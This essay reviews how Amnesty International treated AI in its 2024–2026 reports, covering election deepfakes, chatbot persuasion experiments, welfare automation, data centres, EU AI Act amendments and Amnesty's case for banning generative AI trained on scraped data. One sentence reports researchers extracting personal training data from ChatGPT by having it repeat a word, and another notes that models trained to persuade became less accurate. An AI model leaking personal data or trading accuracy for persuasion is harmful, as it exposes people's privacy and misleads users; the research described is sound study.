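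*AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (Stockwell et al., 2024) reports 16 viral AI fakes in the British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. The researchers, at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found no evidence that AI had changed a result. But they concluded that in the United States, AI-generated material had amplified other disinformation and inflamed political debate.

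That last finding is close to Amnesty's prediction, which was only that generative AI would make an existing problem worse. But nobody has shown that it made the problem much worse. The more extreme prediction that spring, that deepfakes would overwhelm voters, was wrong for 2024.

### Why a low count does not settle the matter

It is tempting to conclude from these numbers that generative AI hardly affected the elections. The numbers can't bear that, for several reasons.

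The counts are minimums because researchers can search public posts, but not private WhatsApp groups or most phone calls. AI-written text is even harder to count, because a comment written by a chatbot looks much like one written by a person, and hardly any such text would end up in a collection of deepfakes.

A count also doesn't measure reach. One convincing recording released the night before a vote could matter more than a thousand clumsy pictures, but Meta's percentage gives every item equal weight. Even the number of views would not be enough, because it doesn't show who believed what they saw or changed their vote as a result. Stockwell and colleagues gave the lack of data on voters' behaviour as a main reason for finding no measurable effect.

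Fakes can also do damage by making people doubt real evidence. In August 2024, Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake the crowd in a photograph of a Detroit rally. The photograph was real, so a count of deepfakes would not include this incident.

Some of the harms that concern a human rights organisation do not affect who wins an election. A sexual deepfake of a woman standing for parliament violates her rights even if she loses no votes, and it may discourage other women from standing.

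None of this is evidence that AI had a large effect. If AI had changed millions of votes in 2024, polls or surveys would probably show some trace of it, and researchers have not found one. They could easily have missed a modest effect. It will be harder to check later elections in the same way because Meta and X have both rolled back fact-checking, as Amnesty International noted in April 2026.

### Chatbots that argue

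Amnesty's forecast was about fake media and targeted messages. Researchers have since focused more on conversation, which Amnesty did not discuss in relation to elections.

About two months before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump (*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, 2025). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of political advertisements tested in earlier US elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by about 1.5 points. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland in 2025, the chatbots shifted opposition voters by about ten points.

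These effects are large for political persuasion, where most methods barely work. But the participants had agreed to take part and pay attention, while a campaign would first have to get people to talk to its chatbot.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports much larger experiments, with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Tailoring arguments to individuals made them only slightly more persuasive, which is some reassurance about the targeting that worried Callamard. Training a model to persuade, and telling it to fill its answers with facts and evidence, increased persuasion far more. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

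## How did AI's place among Amnesty's priorities change in 2025 and 2026?

After April 2024, AI dropped out of the headlines of Amnesty's annual report, but the global analysis still covered it. Meanwhile, Amnesty's demands became tougher. In April 2026 it called for a ban on AI systems that are incompatible with human rights law, and a month later it argued that the best-known chatbots and image generators are among those systems.

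Amnesty International made this argument in a separate 2026 briefing, titled *Unlawful by design* online and *Violations in the Shell* on its cover.

| | April 2024 | April 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preface | Generative AI in the first paragraph | No mention of AI | Autonomous weapons only |
| Headline points of the press release | One of three is about AI | "Tech transformations", in a list | No technology |
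| AI harms in the global analysis | Welfare, facial recognition, possible risks from generative AI | Welfare, policing, migration, military use | Data centres, working conditions, policing, migration, military use |
| Main demand on AI | Regulate it, and ban facial recognition | Do more to regulate it | Binding rules, including a ban on AI that is incompatible with human rights law |

### Out of the headlines

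Callamard's April 2025 preface comes closest to discussing AI where she writes that social media algorithms amplified wartime propaganda. Amnesty International mentioned AI in part of one sentence in that year's press release, accusing governments of entrenching discrimination and inequality by increasing their use of AI. Callamard directed her sharpest remarks on technology at the "tech billionaires" Trump had seated prominently at his inauguration.

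The April 2026 preface, republished as Amnesty International's *The State of Human Rights in 2025/26* (2026), mentions a UN vote on autonomous weapons and, in passing, "technological hegemony".

Amnesty did not explain the change. The most likely reason is that other events took priority over AI, above all the genocide that Amnesty found Israel was committing in Gaza, Trump's return to office and the attacks on the International Criminal Court. Amnesty had also tied its 2024 headline on AI to that year's elections, which were now over.

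AI lost the extra prominence that Amnesty International gave it in the preface and press release in April 2024, but its rank in the global analysis hardly changed. Amnesty listed technology last among the trends that year. It did the same in the April 2025 edition, placing the misuse of technology after armed conflict, repression of dissent, discrimination, and economic and climate injustice. In 2026, Amnesty kept it last and added cuts in humanitarian aid ahead of it.

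Generative AI fell further. A year after its warning, Amnesty mentioned it in neither the preface nor the global analysis.

### Cheaper government and a race with China

The April 2025 global analysis was mainly about governments' use of AI. Amnesty International argued that states were building AI into welfare, policing, migration control and the military, often citing efficiency or savings, and that this compounded existing discrimination. It named Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden as countries where automated welfare systems had led to discrimination against racialised people, women and people on low incomes.

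It also described entity resolution, in which software works out which records in different databases belong to the same person, and used India as its example. A wrong match could attribute somebody else's income or car to a claimant, much as Serbia's registry counted money for a funeral as income.

The point about saving money usefully adds to the 2024 argument. Human review and appeals are expensive, so a government that automates to cut costs has a reason to cut them too. But Amnesty gave no figures for the savings or the errors.

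Its examples were also still mostly older kinds of automation. The 2026 briefing does describe a generative AI tool in British welfare, A-cubed, which drew on thousands of guidance documents to advise staff on helping claimants into work. Amnesty warned that such tools could introduce significant errors and lead staff to trust them too much, but the government had dropped A-cubed by then.

Amnesty's other new argument in 2025 was that regulation was slow because of industry influence, the change of US administration and the idea that the United States and China are in an arms race. According to Amnesty, this idea encourages governments to develop AI quickly and without checks for the sake of national security, and to treat regulation as an obstacle to innovation.

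This is plausible, but Amnesty named no law that talk of a race had blocked. It said the effect was global, yet the EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, during the supposed race, and China had adopted binding rules on generative AI a year earlier.

### Data centres, workers and foreign students

In April 2026 the global analysis had a separate heading for AI and covered generative AI again. This time Amnesty International looked at what it takes to make and run the technology. Data centres need energy, water for cooling and minerals for hardware, and Amnesty linked them to environmental damage nearby. It reported growing local opposition to them in Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and the United States. It also reported that workers, from Silicon Valley offices to outsourced content moderation and data labelling in Africa, were organising for safer conditions.

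These harms don't depend on what a chatbot says or who uses it, so they are easier to check than a forecast about disinformation. The passage has no footnotes or figures, but the May briefing has some of both. Google's greenhouse gas emissions had risen 48% since 2019, according to the company's 2024 report, and Microsoft's rose 29% between 2020 and 2024. The briefing attributes the increases largely to data centres, which also run search, video and ordinary cloud services, so the figures don't show how much was due to generative AI.

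The briefing also describes resistance to an Amazon project in Querétaro, a Mexican state short of water. Amazon replied that its design there uses air cooling and will not need water for cooling in normal operation. Microsoft told Amnesty that it intended to be "water positive" by 2030 and to keep the electricity costs of its data centres off household bills.

The best-known case of AI surveillance in the April 2026 edition comes from the United States, where Amnesty International said in the press release that the authorities had used "AI-powered surveillance tools" to target foreign students who expressed solidarity with Palestinians, and who then faced arrest and deportation. The global analysis mentions only "surveillance tools", used against student and migrant protesters. As in 2024, the press release emphasized AI more than the report did. Under either description, this threat was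 more direct than most in the 2024 edition, because a student could be deported for a political opinion.

### Weaker rules in Europe

In April 2026, Amnesty complained that the new rules on AI, such as India's AI Governance Guidelines, were non-binding or very broad. It was more worried about the EU, which it had earlier credited with limiting some of the worst uses of AI. The EU was now presenting changes to its technology laws as a way to cut "red tape", but Amnesty said they were meant to weaken existing safeguards, including the AI Act.

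The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the EU's amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These systems include many used in welfare, policing and border control, where Amnesty had its strongest evidence of harm, so the delay supports its complaint.

But the amendment also banned AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The European Commission (December 2026) announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* that the ban was in effect. Amnesty's briefing had described a case in one Spanish town where somebody used an "undressing app" to make sexual images of more than 30 women and girls.

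Enforcement has also become stronger for the largest models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, The Next Web, August 2026). The Act is therefore weaker in some respects and stronger in others than it was in April 2024.

### Autonomous weapons and human control

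In the April 2024 edition, Amnesty hoped for a treaty by 2026 on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. The April 2025 global analysis did not mention these weapons, although it listed the military among the users of AI.

Autonomous weapons returned in the April 2026 report as a rare piece of good news, after 156 states voted for a resolution on them in a committee of the UN General Assembly. Callamard wrote in the preface that the states had voted "for negotiations" on an international instrument. The report's global analysis more exactly describes the resolution as calling for states to finish work on the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations". That is an earlier stage, and it left little chance of a treaty by 2026.

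Amnesty's own demand was for a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and strictly controls the rest.

The opening chapters of the 2025 and 2026 editions cover AI harms caused by people who are in control, such as officials who deny benefits, police who monitor protesters and companies that build data centres. They do not discuss the danger that people could lose control of advanced AI systems, though they come closest to it when they cover autonomous weapons.

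The May 2026 briefing discusses a milder problem, automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement. Its main example predates generative AI. Virginia Eubanks found in 2018 that US child protection case workers were deferring to a risk score, sometimes with devastating results for families.

The survey records what happened to people in the previous year, which partly explains the omission. But Amnesty still made forecasts about elections.

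### The case for banning chatbots

The May 2026 briefing is about "standalone" generative AI, Amnesty's term for products marketed solely for generating content. It covers ChatGPT, DALL-E, Gemini, Midjourney, Llama, Stable Diffusion and DeepSeek. Amnesty compared what it could learn about them with international human rights law, using academic research, press investigations, reports by other organisations and the companies' own documents. The central argument concerns privacy and runs as follows:

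1. The right to privacy covers personal information even when it is publicly available.
2. Any interference with privacy must have a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, and must be necessary and proportionate.
3. Companies train their models on text and images that software has copied from the web in bulk (web scraping), including personal data, without people's knowledge or consent.
4. Indiscriminate collection on this scale can never be proportionate.
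5. Systems built this way therefore violate the right to privacy "by design", and states should prohibit them.

The first two steps are well established. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects privacy, and UN human rights bodies have said that publicly shared information is still protected.

For the third, Amnesty had good evidence about older systems. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, partly on Common Crawl, an archive that by then covered at least 60 million web domains. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney relied on a database of links to at least 2.3 billion captioned images. In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to reveal sensitive personal data from its training by telling it to repeat the word "poem".

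Amnesty had less evidence about newer systems. It acknowledged that there was no information on GPT-5's training data and judged it "highly likely" that newer models build on the same kind of data as earlier ones. That guess is reasonable, and the companies could confirm or refute it by publishing what they use. The briefing is less reliable on how the systems work. One passage classes DALL-E with image generators in which two networks compete, but the next describes it as a diffusion model, which works differently.

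The second main argument concerns discrimination. When researchers asked DALL-E for pictures of Australian pharmacists, about 30% of the people shown were women, compared with 64% of actual Australian pharmacists, and nobody had dark skin. Abeba Birhane and colleagues found in 2023 that hateful content increased as training datasets grew, which would make the problem worse for the largest models.

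The briefing also discusses chatbots' role in elections. The Dutch data protection authority found that they gave distorted voting advice, under-representing centrist parties and directing users to the far right or the green-labour side. Amnesty treated this as a matter of freedom of thought, a right that few courts have had to apply to software.

### What the companies replied

Amnesty wrote to ten companies, and five replied: OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Intel and Amazon. Four of the six companies whose models it had examined did not reply: Google, Midjourney, Stability AI (which makes Stable Diffusion) and DeepSeek.

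Meta said it did not have time to answer in detail and sent links to its policies and reports. OpenAI said it limited the use of personal information in training, for example by leaving out sources that collect large amounts of it, and that it trained its models not to answer requests for private information about people.

Amnesty responded that it had not verified this claim and that the claim did not "directly impact the findings". But it should matter a good deal, because Amnesty defines unlawful web scraping as bulk collection "without protection against non-consensual collection of personal data". Amnesty needed to find out how well OpenAI's filters work, since effective filters might put the company's scraping outside that definition and poor ones would strengthen Amnesty's case.

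### Is mass scraping unlawful?

Amnesty's conclusion is close to circular as worded, because almost anyone would agree that systems built on *unlawful* scraping raise legal problems. The dispute is over whether scraping the web to train AI is unlawful.

Amnesty was inconsistent about whether these systems violate the law. Its chapter on legal standards says some tools "risk violating" privacy laws, and that this may depend on consent, whether collecting the data serves a legitimate interest, how secure it is and whether people can exercise their rights over it. The Freelance's *Amnesty International denounces 'AI' breaches of human rights*, a sympathetic article in a publication for freelance journalists, quotes that passage. Amnesty's executive summary calls the systems "fundamentally incompatible" with human rights law, while the concluding chapter says only that many of their design features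 "appear incompatible" with aspects of it.

The conditional version is closer to current law. The covenant binds states, so a company's duties depend mainly on national law and non-binding UN principles. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, consent is only one of several grounds for using personal data. A company can also rely on a legitimate interest if people's rights do not outweigh it. Weighing that interest against those rights requires a judgement about each case, whereas Amnesty's fourth step rules out all indiscriminate collection in advance.

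That step comes from Amnesty's work on facial recognition, and the comparison is only partly convincing. In both cases companies collect people's images and words without asking. But a facial recognition database is built to identify individuals, while a language model's developer usually has no interest in any particular person. The harm to someone whose old forum post is among trillions of words is harder to see, unless the model repeats the post.

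Regulators had not settled the matter either. The briefing cites Italy's data protection authority, which formally accused OpenAI in January 2024 of breaking the GDPR, and an investigation in Poland. It also cites a Munich court's ruling against OpenAI, but that case was about copyright in song lyrics, not privacy.

Amnesty's press release, *Enormous data pipelines powering major generative AI systems*, defines unlawful scraping more broadly than the briefing does, as "the bulk and mass collection of training data through the web". This definition omits the briefing's words about protecting personal data, so it would cover even a developer who had removed all personal data.

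### Could a ban work?

JURIST's *Amnesty International raises concerns about use of unlawful data collection systems* made the proposal sound milder by reporting a call to prohibit the "data collection systems", when Amnesty wanted states to prohibit the AI products themselves. Some readers in a forum thread that mccd started on *Unlawful by design* noticed how far the proposal went. One worried that a ban might restrict web scraping in general, and another, who agreed with much of the briefing, feared that people would dismiss it as "untenable idealism".

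Amnesty responds to the second worry by arguing that mass scraping is a choice. It points to small language models, which need less data and computing power and often train on material from one industry or place. But developers can also train small models on scraped text, or on the output of a larger model trained on it. Amnesty also says in the briefing that most large commercial systems "cannot function" without scraping. Under the ban, developers would have to withdraw those systems or start again with much less data.

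Amnesty's definition of "standalone" excludes generative features inside larger products, such as a word processor. A state that followed its recommendation could therefore prohibit a chatbot while allowing the same model in office software. A ban would also be hard to enforce against models such as Llama and Stable Diffusion, which people have already downloaded and can run on their own computers.

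The briefing's demand on discrimination might be even broader. In the conclusion, Amnesty calls for a ban on standalone systems that have "demonstrated patterns of discrimination", and it says that researchers consistently find such biases. Taken literally, the ban could cover nearly every large model, even if its developer had obtained the data lawfully.

In April 2024, Amnesty called for bans only on technologies on which it had documented cases, but in 2026 it proposed banning some of the most widely used AI products based on a legal argument and other people's research. The briefing also includes more conventional proposals that governments could adopt without accepting that chatbots are unlawful, including human rights assessments before a system's release and disclosure of how companies collect training data.
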